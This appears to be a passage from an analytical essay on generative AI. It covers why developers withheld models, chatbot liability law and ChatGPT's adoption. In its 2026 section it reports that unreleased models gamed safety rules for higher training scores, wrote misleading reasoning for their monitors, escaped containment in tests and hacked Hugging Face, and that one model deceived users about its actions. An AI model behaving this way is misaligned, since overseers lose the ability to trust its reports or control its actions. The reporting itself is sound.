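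Search was still earning well in late 2026. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue from Google Search and related services at $63.35 billion, up 12% from a year earlier. At the 2025 rate of five trillion searches a year, that would be about five cents per search, though the true figure is probably lower because the number of searches had grown. Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) reports that advertising clicks rose by 8% and the price per click by 4%, which together almost exactly match the 12% rise in revenue.

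TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026) reports that AI Mode earned less per query than traditional search, though Google didn't disclose how much less. Philipp Schindler, the company's chief business officer, said that most AI Mode queries were additional to the searches people already made. If so, many of them brought in some revenue without displacing a more profitable search. Computation had become a minor expense for short answers. Google was also expanding advertising in AI Mode to more countries to raise revenue per query.

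## Why developers withheld generative models, and who answers for what they say

Developers kept some generative models from the public for reasons other than computing costs. Between 2016 and 2022, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta each restricted or withdrew at least one model that could hold a conversation or write an article. They mostly cited misuse and damage to their reputation. They seldom mentioned lawsuits, although American law offered much less certain protection for what a model wrote than for what a search engine listed.

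### Tay

Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016, aiming it at Americans aged 18 to 24. Anyone could write to it, and Microsoft meant it to learn from its conversations. Within hours, groups of users were sending it racist and sexist remarks, partly through a function that made Tay repeat whatever someone typed. Tay also began making similar remarks in its own replies. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and 95,000 tweets.

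Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised and said the company had tested Tay with many kinds of users but had overlooked this sort of coordinated attack. Microsoft had some reason for optimism, because XiaoIce had been talking to millions of people in China since 2014. But conversations with XiaoIce were usually private, whereas Tay replied in public, which gave anyone who wanted to embarrass Microsoft an audience.

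Microsoft released another English-language chatbot, Zo, to the public within nine months of Tay, although writers often cite Tay to explain why companies grew wary of chatbots. Zo avoided subjects such as politics and religion, so Microsoft's response was to limit the topics while keeping the chatbot open to everyone.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model of about 1.5 billion parameters, releasing only a version with 124 million. It said people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or produce spam and abuse in bulk. Bommasani and colleagues describe the delay as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI released two intermediate versions in May and August and the full model in November. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that OpenAI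 did research internally and with outside partners during those nine months.

By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It seems more likely that there was little misuse to prevent than that the precaution worked, because the full model was effectively public by August. That month two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. No wave of machine-written propaganda followed their release or OpenAI's.

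Staged release usually means opening a model to larger and larger groups while it is tested. OpenAI mainly staged GPT-2 by model size, and anyone could download each version as it came out. For GPT-3, it limited who could use the model, requiring developers to join a waiting list from June 2020. Those OpenAI admitted sent their text to a model on its servers and never received the weights, the trained numbers needed to run a copy.

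OpenAI gave several reasons for this arrangement: few people had the computers to run such a large model, the fees would pay for research, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused the service. It also reviewed products before developers could open them to the public. Jason Rohrer ran a website that let people design chatbots, and one user had built an imitation of his dead fiancée. In 2021 OpenAI told Rohrer to filter and monitor the conversations. He refused, and OpenAI ended his access.

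OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021, saying that better safeguards had made this possible. Until then, GPT-3 had few users partly because OpenAI limited access, so the small number of users is weak evidence of how many people wanted the model.

### LaMDA and Galactica

In May 2021 Google presented LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, but let only its own staff use it. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who had worked on LaMDA and its predecessor Meena, reportedly pressed for a public release. When executives refused, the two left and founded Character Technologies. In August 2022 Google let small groups of Americans try LaMDA in an app with a few fixed demonstrations, one of which was limited to conversations about dogs.

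After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, answered that the company faced more "reputational risk" than a startup and had to move more cautiously. People relied on Google for correct answers, so a chatbot that made things up could damage its already very profitable business. OpenAI had no search engine to protect. Google nevertheless released Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, in March 2023.

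Meta's Galactica shows that the same fault could end one product and not another. Meta launched it in November 2022 as a tool for science, trained on 48 million papers, textbooks and other technical texts. It could write an encyclopaedia article or summarise research on request. Scientists soon got it to write an article on the history of bears in space, and fluent articles about nonexistent research with invented references.

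Meta took down the public demonstration of Galactica, which anyone could try in a browser, after three days. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed people who had misused it for fun. The model's weights stayed online, so researchers with the right equipment could go on using it.

ChatGPT also invented references, but OpenAI presented it as a preview of a general chatbot. Meta had promised that its model would provide scientific knowledge, so errors about science were much more damaging.

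### Staged release or open release

Bommasani and colleagues recommended staged release for models that companies had trained on proprietary data and were unlikely to publish. Outsiders would audit such a model during the early stages, before its general release. Because querying the model would not be enough, auditors might also need its training data and its gradients, which measure how small changes to the inputs or parameters would change the output.

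Their main concern was who would choose the auditors. A company that picks its own early testers can favour friendly ones, and a tester who publishes unflattering results may lose access. They therefore proposed a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, to decide who got early access. The board would draw people from many disciplines and parts of society, because specialists in one field would miss problems that were obvious to others.

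They also argued for giving more people access to the models themselves. Few teams could build a foundation model, and even together those teams couldn't think of every good use or every test that might reveal an unexpected ability. With access, speakers of languages with little written material could adapt a model trained mostly on other languages.

Open release would also help people who wanted to do harm. Bommasani and colleagues thought that a government planning a large disinformation campaign could probably build its own model, so publishing one would add little to that danger. It would instead help people who could use a model but not build one, such as spammers, writers of fake reviews and students who cheat. Bommasani and colleagues judged that the advantages of release outweighed this risk.

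That judgment depends on the worst thing an unskilled person could do with the model. In 2021, that was to cause a nuisance. If a model can guide someone with no expertise through breaking into a hospital's computers, releasing it is dangerous even though a government could have built the same model, because this person could not have built it.

Open release also can't be undone. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) points out that a developer can in theory restrict or block access to a closed model when people misuse it, but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Weights can also leak before the developer plans to publish them. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, intending to publish the weights later, but they leaked within 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

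*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests a way to learn about misuse before publishing a model's weights. A developer would offer larger and larger versions through its own servers, watch what people did with them, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happened. But a larger version could still gain a dangerous ability suddenly, just as GPT-3 suddenly gained the ability to add.

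It also proposes giving trusted auditors special access, and mentions the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release in 2023. Such tests let outsiders examine an unreleased model, but OpenAI decided whom to invite.

### Section 230 and a model's own words

American companies that ran ranking systems had known since the 1990s that they would rarely be liable for what users posted. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not the platform that hosts the post or the search engine that links to it.

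The protection doesn't apply to information that the service itself helped to create. A search engine can point to the author of each page it lists, but when a chatbot composes a false accusation, there may be no author other than the service.

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) gives an example involving co-author Mark Lemley, a law professor. An early version of ChatGPT falsely wrote that a court had found him liable for misappropriating trade secrets. The model need not have copied this claim from anywhere. Lemley had written academic articles about trade secrets, which may have been enough for the model to connect his name with stealing them.

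Google has also had to defend text that its software only selected. Colin O'Kroley searched Google for his name and found a snippet with the words "indecency with a child" just before it. The source page listed two unrelated court cases, and Google's software had joined the end of one to the beginning of the other. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because all the words came from someone else's page.

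Henderson and colleagues expect that a chatbot that only quotes would often get the same protection, but could lose it by changing the meaning of what it quotes. When asked what to do during a seizure, one system they describe answered with a passage from a medical page's list of things not to do.

A chatbot that retrieves several pages and paraphrases them is harder to classify, because it may add a claim that none of them contains. If the answer links to a respectable source, readers will assume that the claim came from there. Henderson and colleagues think Section 230 will often give no protection when a model answers without sources.

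How a company trains its model could also affect its liability. If it hires people to write sample answers, the output starts to look like the company's own speech. Ratings from ordinary users may count as information from someone else, so relying on them could strengthen a legal defence. The law might therefore encourage companies to train on user ratings, even though that is riskier. Users can manipulate a model through their ratings, and they can push it towards flattery without meaning to, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

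Some people dispute that chatbots fall outside Section 230. The lawyer Jess Miers argued in 2023 that the law should cover them because their output derives from text that other people wrote. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who drafted the law as members of Congress, disagreed. Two senators introduced a bill that year to exclude generative AI explicitly, which suggests the question was unsettled.

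### Recommendations are in dispute as well

The best-known judicial comment on whether Section 230 covers generative AI comes from a case about a recommender system. Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, died in the Paris attacks of November 2015. Her family sued Google, arguing that YouTube had recommended Islamic State videos and that recommending a video is Google's own act even when someone else made the video.

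At the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch said AI could now write poetry and polemics. He suggested that this went beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and would not be protected by Section 230. The remark has no legal force because it was a hypothetical leading to a question about YouTube. In May the Court sent the case back without interpreting Section 230, because it thought the family suing Google was unlikely to show that the company had aided the attackers.

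A federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, went further in *Anderson v. TikTok*. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old from Pennsylvania, died in 2021 after copying a "Blackout Challenge" video, in which people choke themselves until they faint. TikTok had placed the video in her feed. A trial court dismissed her mother's lawsuit under Section 230, but the Third Circuit revived most of it in August 2024.

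The Third Circuit relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from the previous month that treated a platform's selection and arrangement of posts as the platform's own expression. Platforms had welcomed that idea because the First Amendment protects expression from government interference. But the Third Circuit concluded that if the feed is TikTok's own speech, it isn't information that someone else provided, so Section 230 doesn't cover it.

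The judges added that the result might have been different if Anderson had found the video by searching for it, so their reasoning puts recommender systems at greater legal risk than search engines. Another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, disagreed in February 2025, holding that Section 230 protected Facebook in a lawsuit over its algorithm because arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them. Ranking is still in a stronger legal position than generation, but the difference is smaller where courts follow *Anderson*.

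### Lawsuits over what chatbots wrote

Mark Walters, an American radio host, brought what was apparently the first lawsuit accusing a chatbot of defamation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint in a real case involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) recounts that after several failed attempts ChatGPT produced a fictitious summary alleging that Walters, who had no connection with the case, was involved in embezzlement.

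OpenAI asked the Georgia court to dismiss the suit, but the judge refused without giving reasons, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. After the two sides exchanged evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds.

Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) connects this finding to ChatGPT's warnings about inaccurate output and to Riehl's admission that he didn't believe the accusation. Cason also found that OpenAI was not at fault, since Walters hadn't shown that it was careless, let alone that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Riehl had never published the accusation, and Cason found that Walters had suffered no damage for which he could recover money.

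These findings don't rule out other claims. Riehl could check the summary against the real complaint, but an employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant may have nothing to check the answer against. The judgment also comes from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it. It rests entirely on defamation law, so it doesn't decide whether Section 230 covers ChatGPT.

Two other lawsuits from 2025 alleged facts that were missing from Walters. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the Capitol riot of January 2021. He said he had told Meta about the error months earlier, which would make it harder for the company to deny fault. Meta settled and took him on as an adviser on political bias. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI-written search summary that falsely described it as being sued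 by the state's attorney general. The solar company said customers had cancelled contracts as a result, which would be a measurable loss.

A company may be held responsible for its chatbot's statements even if another company built the software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about 800 Canadian dollars because a chatbot on its website had misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Its decision didn't depend on whether the chatbot had generated the answer or picked it from a list.

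Lawsuits over deaths have relied on a different theory, product liability. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a chatbot service run by Character Technologies. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, arguing among other things that Character.AI was a defective product.

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed. She allowed the product liability claims only where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, and not the ideas expressed in the conversations. This distinction could also matter under Section 230, which doesn't bar some claims about defective products.

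The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Because they settled, no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

Families have brought similar cases against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who killed himself in April 2025, sued that August, and seven more lawsuits followed in November. Several of the suits challenged the decision to release GPT-4o, alleging that OpenAI cut short its safety tests to launch the model before a competing Google product.

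### How much liability held companies back

Legal uncertainty alone can't explain why companies kept their chatbots private, because the law was no clearer when they released them. ChatGPT appeared three months before the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez*. Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in the same month as the hearing, and Google released Bard before the decision. The decision didn't settle whether Section 230 protects a model's words.

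Legal risk could still have been one of several reasons to withhold the models. Before ChatGPT, Google could avoid both lawsuits and embarrassment by keeping LaMDA private, and it appeared to lose little by doing so. Afterwards, keeping LaMDA private meant letting a rival win over Google's users. The same legal risk might therefore have tipped the decision against release in 2021 but not in 2023.

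There is little direct evidence that fear of legal liability was ever decisive in withholding models. Companies rarely publish their legal advice, so their silence proves nothing by itself. But outside lawyers knew about the risk, and Bommasani and colleagues discussed liability for harmful output in 2021. A year later, Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic named cost, engineering talent, safety concerns and a lack of standards for responsible deployment as the main barriers to developing and deploying large models, but did not include lawsuits.

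Liability has had a more visible effect on the products. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had described him as a criminal in a bribery case, when he had reported the bribery. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write certain names, including his. Warnings about mistakes are an even simpler precaution, and they helped OpenAI win the Walters case.

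The law probably did more to help companies deploy ranking systems than to make developers withhold generative models. Section 230 let companies show people billions of posts and pages without checking each one or fearing a lawsuit over every false statement. Without it, ranking systems would have been much more expensive to offer to the public, and the gap in public deployment between them and generative models would have been smaller.

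### Models withheld in 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic was again holding back models because of what people might do with them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in passages quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Anthropic had found these programs, which detect dangerous requests and answers, inadequate for stronger models. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that halting AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies must slow down enough to steer it safely.

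Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Separately, it delayed training another model by six weeks, though CyberScoop does not distinguish this delay from these measures. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company postponed the training to make the weights harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment, or how well it follows people's intentions and values. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

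OpenAI had also cited misuse in 2019, but it was then a small laboratory with no product to sell. Anthropic had customers waiting and had just listed its shares, which rose by about 7% after the announcement. One morning's trading can't show what the delays will cost, but investors evidently didn't treat them as a disaster.

A week earlier, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than any they sold. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some had learned to get around safety rules when that earned a higher score in training, or had written misleading accounts of their reasoning for the people monitoring them.

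The sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed the main point in its response. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

In 2019 OpenAI feared that other people would misuse GPT-2, and keeping the model private addressed this risk, at least until someone made a copy. But using a model privately is also risky if it may act against its developer's wishes. Even a model with no public users can harm or benefit outsiders. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. An unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's model, also produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem more than 150 years old.

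Some employees wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training them. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". By then the company had brought in outside evaluators, including the research group METR, and given them access to its models similar to that of employees. The evaluators could examine models before release, as Bommasani and colleagues had recommended in 2021, but Anthropic had no neutral board to choose them.

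## Whether foundation models made generative systems widespread

The third premise was a forecast. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues expected generative systems to be widely deployed, but they gave no date or number. The forecast came true by almost any standard, since more than a billion people were using a single generative product every week by late 2026. It is less clear that foundation models were the reason, because OpenAI had been offering GPT-3 for over two years before generative AI reached a mass audience.

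### The mechanism proposed in 2021

Under the older approach, a company that wanted software to sort customer complaints would collect thousands of complaints, pay people to label them, and train a model on the result. If it then wanted to sort job applications, it had to start again. A foundation model spreads the cost of one large training run over many such tasks. For some of them, a written prompt can replace the labelled dataset.

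Bommasani and colleagues saw early signs in research that foundation models were becoming widespread. Before 2019, self-supervised training of language models was one research area among many. By 2021, developers built almost all of the best language-processing systems by adapting a few models such as BERT. Bommasani and colleagues thought foundation models might become a general-purpose technology, economists' term for a technology, such as electricity, that spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving and makes other inventions possible.

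Their discussion of environmental costs includes a break-even calculation. Suppose training the foundation model takes energy *F*, adapting it to one task takes *a*, and building a separate model for that task would take *s*. After *n* tasks, the foundation model has saved energy if

*F* + *na* < *ns*, or *n* > *F* / (*s* − *a*)

Bommasani and colleagues estimate that BERT has to be used for about 80 tasks to save as much energy as its training consumed. Each task therefore saves about one-eightieth of the training energy, and after 800 tasks the net saving would be nine times the training energy.

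This is a good argument for reusing a model, but it has little bearing on generation. People mostly use BERT to classify and rank, so all 80 tasks could be classification or ranking. The calculation also leaves out the energy needed to run the finished product, which matters more for a chatbot because it has to compute every answer. Adapting a model to a task can also take few resources even if nobody wants the task done.

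The forecast was also that developers would turn one model into many products. With ChatGPT, users did much of the adapting themselves by typing what they wanted, so OpenAI didn't need to anticipate each task or build a product for it.

### ChatGPT's launch and growth

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", and by 5 December more than a million people had registered. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, reports that ChatGPT had over 100 million weekly users after one year, almost 350 million after two, and over 700 million by the end of July 2025.

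OpenAI announced 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. According to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, the total passed a billion in August, and OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion by late September. The last 200 million were added in under two months, which is suspiciously quick given that the previous 100 million took about six. OpenAI called the September figure "our collective 1.2B weekly users", so it may have started counting other products too. The figure was still "over 1.2 billion" in early December, according to a Bloomberg report cited in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

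These are counts of accounts and browsers, so a person who uses ChatGPT on two devices without logging in counts twice. But the analytics company Sensor Tower reached a similar total, estimating that ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users in May 2026. By the same method, it estimated 662 million for Google's chatbot Gemini, well below the 900 million Google announced that month.

ChatGPT took about 44 months to reach a billion users, compared with 49 for TikTok, 92 for Instagram and 103 for Facebook. The gap would be larger if all four were measured the same way, because OpenAI counts weekly users and the others count monthly ones. But ChatGPT also launched when more people were online than in Facebook's early years. Fewer than a billion people used the internet when Facebook opened to Harvard students in 2004.

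People also came to use ChatGPT more. Daily messages from consumer accounts rose from 451 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a year later, and Chatterji and colleagues found that usage grew even among people who had signed up long before. They attribute this partly to better models and partly to users slowly discovering what existing models could do. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The sample excludes anyone who sent no messages in the first four weeks, so it leaves out people who lost interest immediately.

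### Why GPT-3 had not done the same

GPT-3 was a foundation model by any definition, and it had 29 months to become popular before ChatGPT appeared. But OpenAI's offering changed several times during those months.

| Period | Who could use it | Model |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 to November 2021 | Developers admitted from a waiting list | GPT-3 as first trained |
| November 2021 to January 2022 | Developers in supported countries, for a fee | Mostly GPT-3 as first trained |
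| January to November 2022 | The same developers, for a fee | Versions tuned to follow instructions |
| From 30 November 2022 | Anyone in a supported country, free, in a chat window | A version tuned for conversation |

The first 17 months are a poor test of demand because there was a waiting list, but the ten months from January 2022 are more informative. During that time, many developers built products on a model that followed instructions fairly well, but none of those products had an audience close to the size of ChatGPT's.

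#### Instruction tuning

A model trained only to predict text will continue a prompt, whether or not the continuation does what the user wants. Given "Which running shoes should I buy?", the original GPT-3 might recommend a shoe, or it might equally add three more questions about shoes, because questions often appear in lists on the web. Experienced users learned to write prompts whose most natural continuation was the answer they wanted, but most people would have concluded that the model was broken.

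Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described a remedy in 2022. They hired contractors to write good answers to sample prompts and fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. It gives each answer a score *r*, which determines how likely a person is to prefer answer A to answer B:

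P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version.

The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This counts against the simplest version of the third premise, that a bigger foundation model brings wide use by itself, because the smaller model was more useful once people had shown it what a good answer looked like.

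Instruction tuning still required a foundation model. Chatterji and colleagues explain that predicting the next word teaches a model a compact representation of text, so it can learn to answer prompts from a manageable number of examples. Developers therefore needed labelled data again, which prompting was supposed to replace, but they could label one set of examples for thousands of tasks instead of one set for each.

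#### The free chat window

ChatGPT launched in November 2022 with a model from a series that OpenAI had finished training early that year, so the launch brought no great leap in raw ability. Anyone could now try the model without paying or writing code, and correct it in the next message if its first answer missed the point. OpenAI had also tuned the model on conversations. These changes reached the public on the same day, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to ChatGPT's widespread use.

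A free chat interface was not enough on its own to make a model widely used, however. In August 2022 Meta released BlenderBot 3, a free chatbot with 175 billion parameters, to the American public. It could search the internet, which ChatGPT could not do at first. It drew press coverage for criticising Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, but few people found a lasting use for it. Meta had built it mainly to converse, while ChatGPT could also fix a spreadsheet formula or rewrite a cover letter.

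GPT-3 did not attract a mass public by itself, which suggests that a foundation model was necessary but not sufficient for this kind of product. Over a hundred million people had already talked to XiaoIce, a chatbot built without a foundation model. But no earlier system could handle as wide a range of requests as GPT-3, and it took tuning and a free, simple interface to make that range available to people who weren't developers.

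#### Competition and investment

Competition helps to explain how other chatbots spread after ChatGPT, but not ChatGPT's own first few months, when it had no serious rival. Fortune (2026) reports estimates that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. ChatGPT was still adding hundreds of millions of users over that period, so its rivals were gaining share in a fast-growing market.

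Two of those rivals had an advantage that OpenAI lacked, because they could add their assistants to products people already used. Meta put Meta AI inside WhatsApp and Instagram, and Google put Gemini on Android phones. Both assistants reached a billion monthly users faster than ChatGPT, Meta AI in 20 months and Gemini in about 41, according to company figures collected by The News in Data. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* suggests that building AI into widely used products could sustain or even speed up growth when chatbot apps run short of new users. Monthly counts from such products are hard to interpret, though, because someone who asks a single question inside WhatsApp counts as a user for the month.

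Investment mattered because most users don't pay. Bloomberg's figures, as reported by DoNews, imply that roughly one in twelve weekly ChatGPT users had a paid plan in December 2026. Someone has to pay for the computing the other eleven use, even though the price of a short answer has fallen a lot. But much of the money came after the product had proved popular. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and announced a far larger investment in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's launch. Investors probably did more to keep the service free as it grew than to make it popular.

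### What people ask for

OpenAI regularly publishes data on the content of ChatGPT messages. A language model sorts the messages into topics so that no person has to read them. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the files covering data up to September 2026.

| Share of consumer messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
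| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Related to work, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Practical guidance is advice that depends on the person asking. Chatterji and colleagues count a request for a training plan suited to a runner's fitness as practical guidance, and a request for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times as seeking information. Requests for information rose from 14% to 24% of messages in the year to July 2025, and the researchers call such requests a very close substitute for web search.

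On the study's figures, the number of writing requests to ChatGPT roughly quadrupled between mid-2024 and mid-2025, from about 160 million a day to 630 million. Their share of all messages fell because total use grew faster, with writing making up about 36% of 451 million daily messages at the start of that period and 24% of 2.6 billion at the end. About two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user had supplied, so writing new text from scratch was a small part of ChatGPT's use.

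The figures for programming are also misleading because programmers had largely moved to specialised tools. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that its sample leaves out business accounts and the coding agent Codex, and so probably understates business and technical work. Chatterji and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which a third of work-related conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned programming, compared with 4.2% of all ChatGPT messages.

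Image generation and voice had also become common. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with OpenAI's Adam Fry, reports 1.5 billion images a week and 250 million weekly voice users. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 was making about two million images a day, roughly a hundredth of the newer rate.

No topic accounts for as much as a third of ChatGPT's messages, and the mix changed considerably in two years without OpenAI having to launch a separate product for each use. This is decent evidence for the part of the 2021 argument that concerns general-purpose technology. Google Translate also had hundreds of millions of users, but they all used it for translation.

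### Where use is uneven

By mid-2025, about 30% of internet users in high-income countries were using ChatGPT every week, according to Epoch AI, compared with around 10% of adults worldwide. OpenAI reports that the number of weekly users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia and in countries with low scores on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, health and education. But relative growth is easier to achieve where few people used ChatGPT to begin with. A country that goes from 1% of adults to 5% has grown fivefold but is still far behind one that went from 10% to 30%.

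A large country can also have many users even if only a modest share of its people use generative models. India has more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the United States, but over four times as many people. OpenAI's figures omit countries where it doesn't operate, including China, where people use domestic chatbots. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* cites a July 2025 report of 250 million users of AI agents in China.

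About 80% of active users had typically masculine first names in the months after the launch, but by September 2026 people with typically feminine names were sending 51.8% of messages worldwide. In some countries, such as Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali, the users with classifiable names are still mostly men.

Age differences have narrowed less. Rijo found that adults aged 18 to 24 sent 39.3% of messages in July 2024 and 30.6% in September 2026. People aged 65 and over make up about a seventh of the world's adults, but their share of messages rose only from 0.9% to 2.7%. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the share of messages from people over 35 rose by more than ten percentage points within a year in France and Czechia. None of these data include children, although many teenagers use chatbots.

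Chatterji and colleagues found that graduates and people in well-paid professions were much more likely to use ChatGPT for work. Use also varies by country. In the second quarter of 2026, more than one in ten messages from Brazil and Colombia concerned images or other media, compared with 7.8% worldwide.

### Personal agents

In the second half of 2026, Meta and OpenAI began offering agents to the public, generative systems that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Meta launched Muse in August as a free service and planned to fund it by taking a cut of the transactions it handles. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October. The number of accounts doesn't show how many people kept using Muse, and XiaoIce's subscriber count had the same problem.

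OpenAI released its own agents, called Dots, more gradually, starting in September with subscribers to its expensive Pro plan. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Dots needed a lot of computing and that a limited launch would help the company learn how people used them (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). In December OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan, saying that its models had become more efficient. This resembles the staged release of GPT-3, except that early access depended on price rather than a waiting list.

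OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an AI agent, called a Dot, that notices a price cut on a television its owner has just bought, checks the shop's policy and requests a refund once the owner approves. The journalist Casey Newton's Dot turned down an invitation to appear on a radio show because it clashed with his schedule, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). The radio producer who received the refusal wasn't a Dots user. Agents could therefore expose far more people to generated text than sign up for them.

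At the end of 2026, agents were still a small part of generative AI. Dots weren't available on ChatGPT's free plan or on Go, its cheapest paid plan, so fewer than a tenth of ChatGPT's users could have had one through a personal subscription. Altman told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday". The day before Dots launched, OpenAI announced it was scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. Dots ran on its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

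### Generative and ranking systems on the same measures

Ranking systems still have more users. According to Veiga, an average of 3.64 billion people a day use at least one of Meta's main apps, three times as many as use ChatGPT in a week. The Meta total includes WhatsApp and Messenger, where people mostly write to one another and ranking plays a small part, but Facebook and Instagram each have well over a billion users.

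Search is a closer comparison, because people take many of the same questions to search engines and chatbots. In a November 2026 interview, Fry said that ChatGPT received about one-fifth as many "search-like queries" as Google (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI hasn't explained how it made the comparison.

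The claim can be roughly checked. Google handled about 14 billion searches a day in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google should be worried*, and a fifth of that is 2.8 billion. The average ChatGPT user sent about 26 messages a week in mid-2025. At that rate, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.4 billion messages a day, so nearly two-thirds of them would have to be search-like for the claim to hold. But writing, practical guidance, media and technical help made up 63% of messages in September 2026, leaving at most 37% for requests for information.

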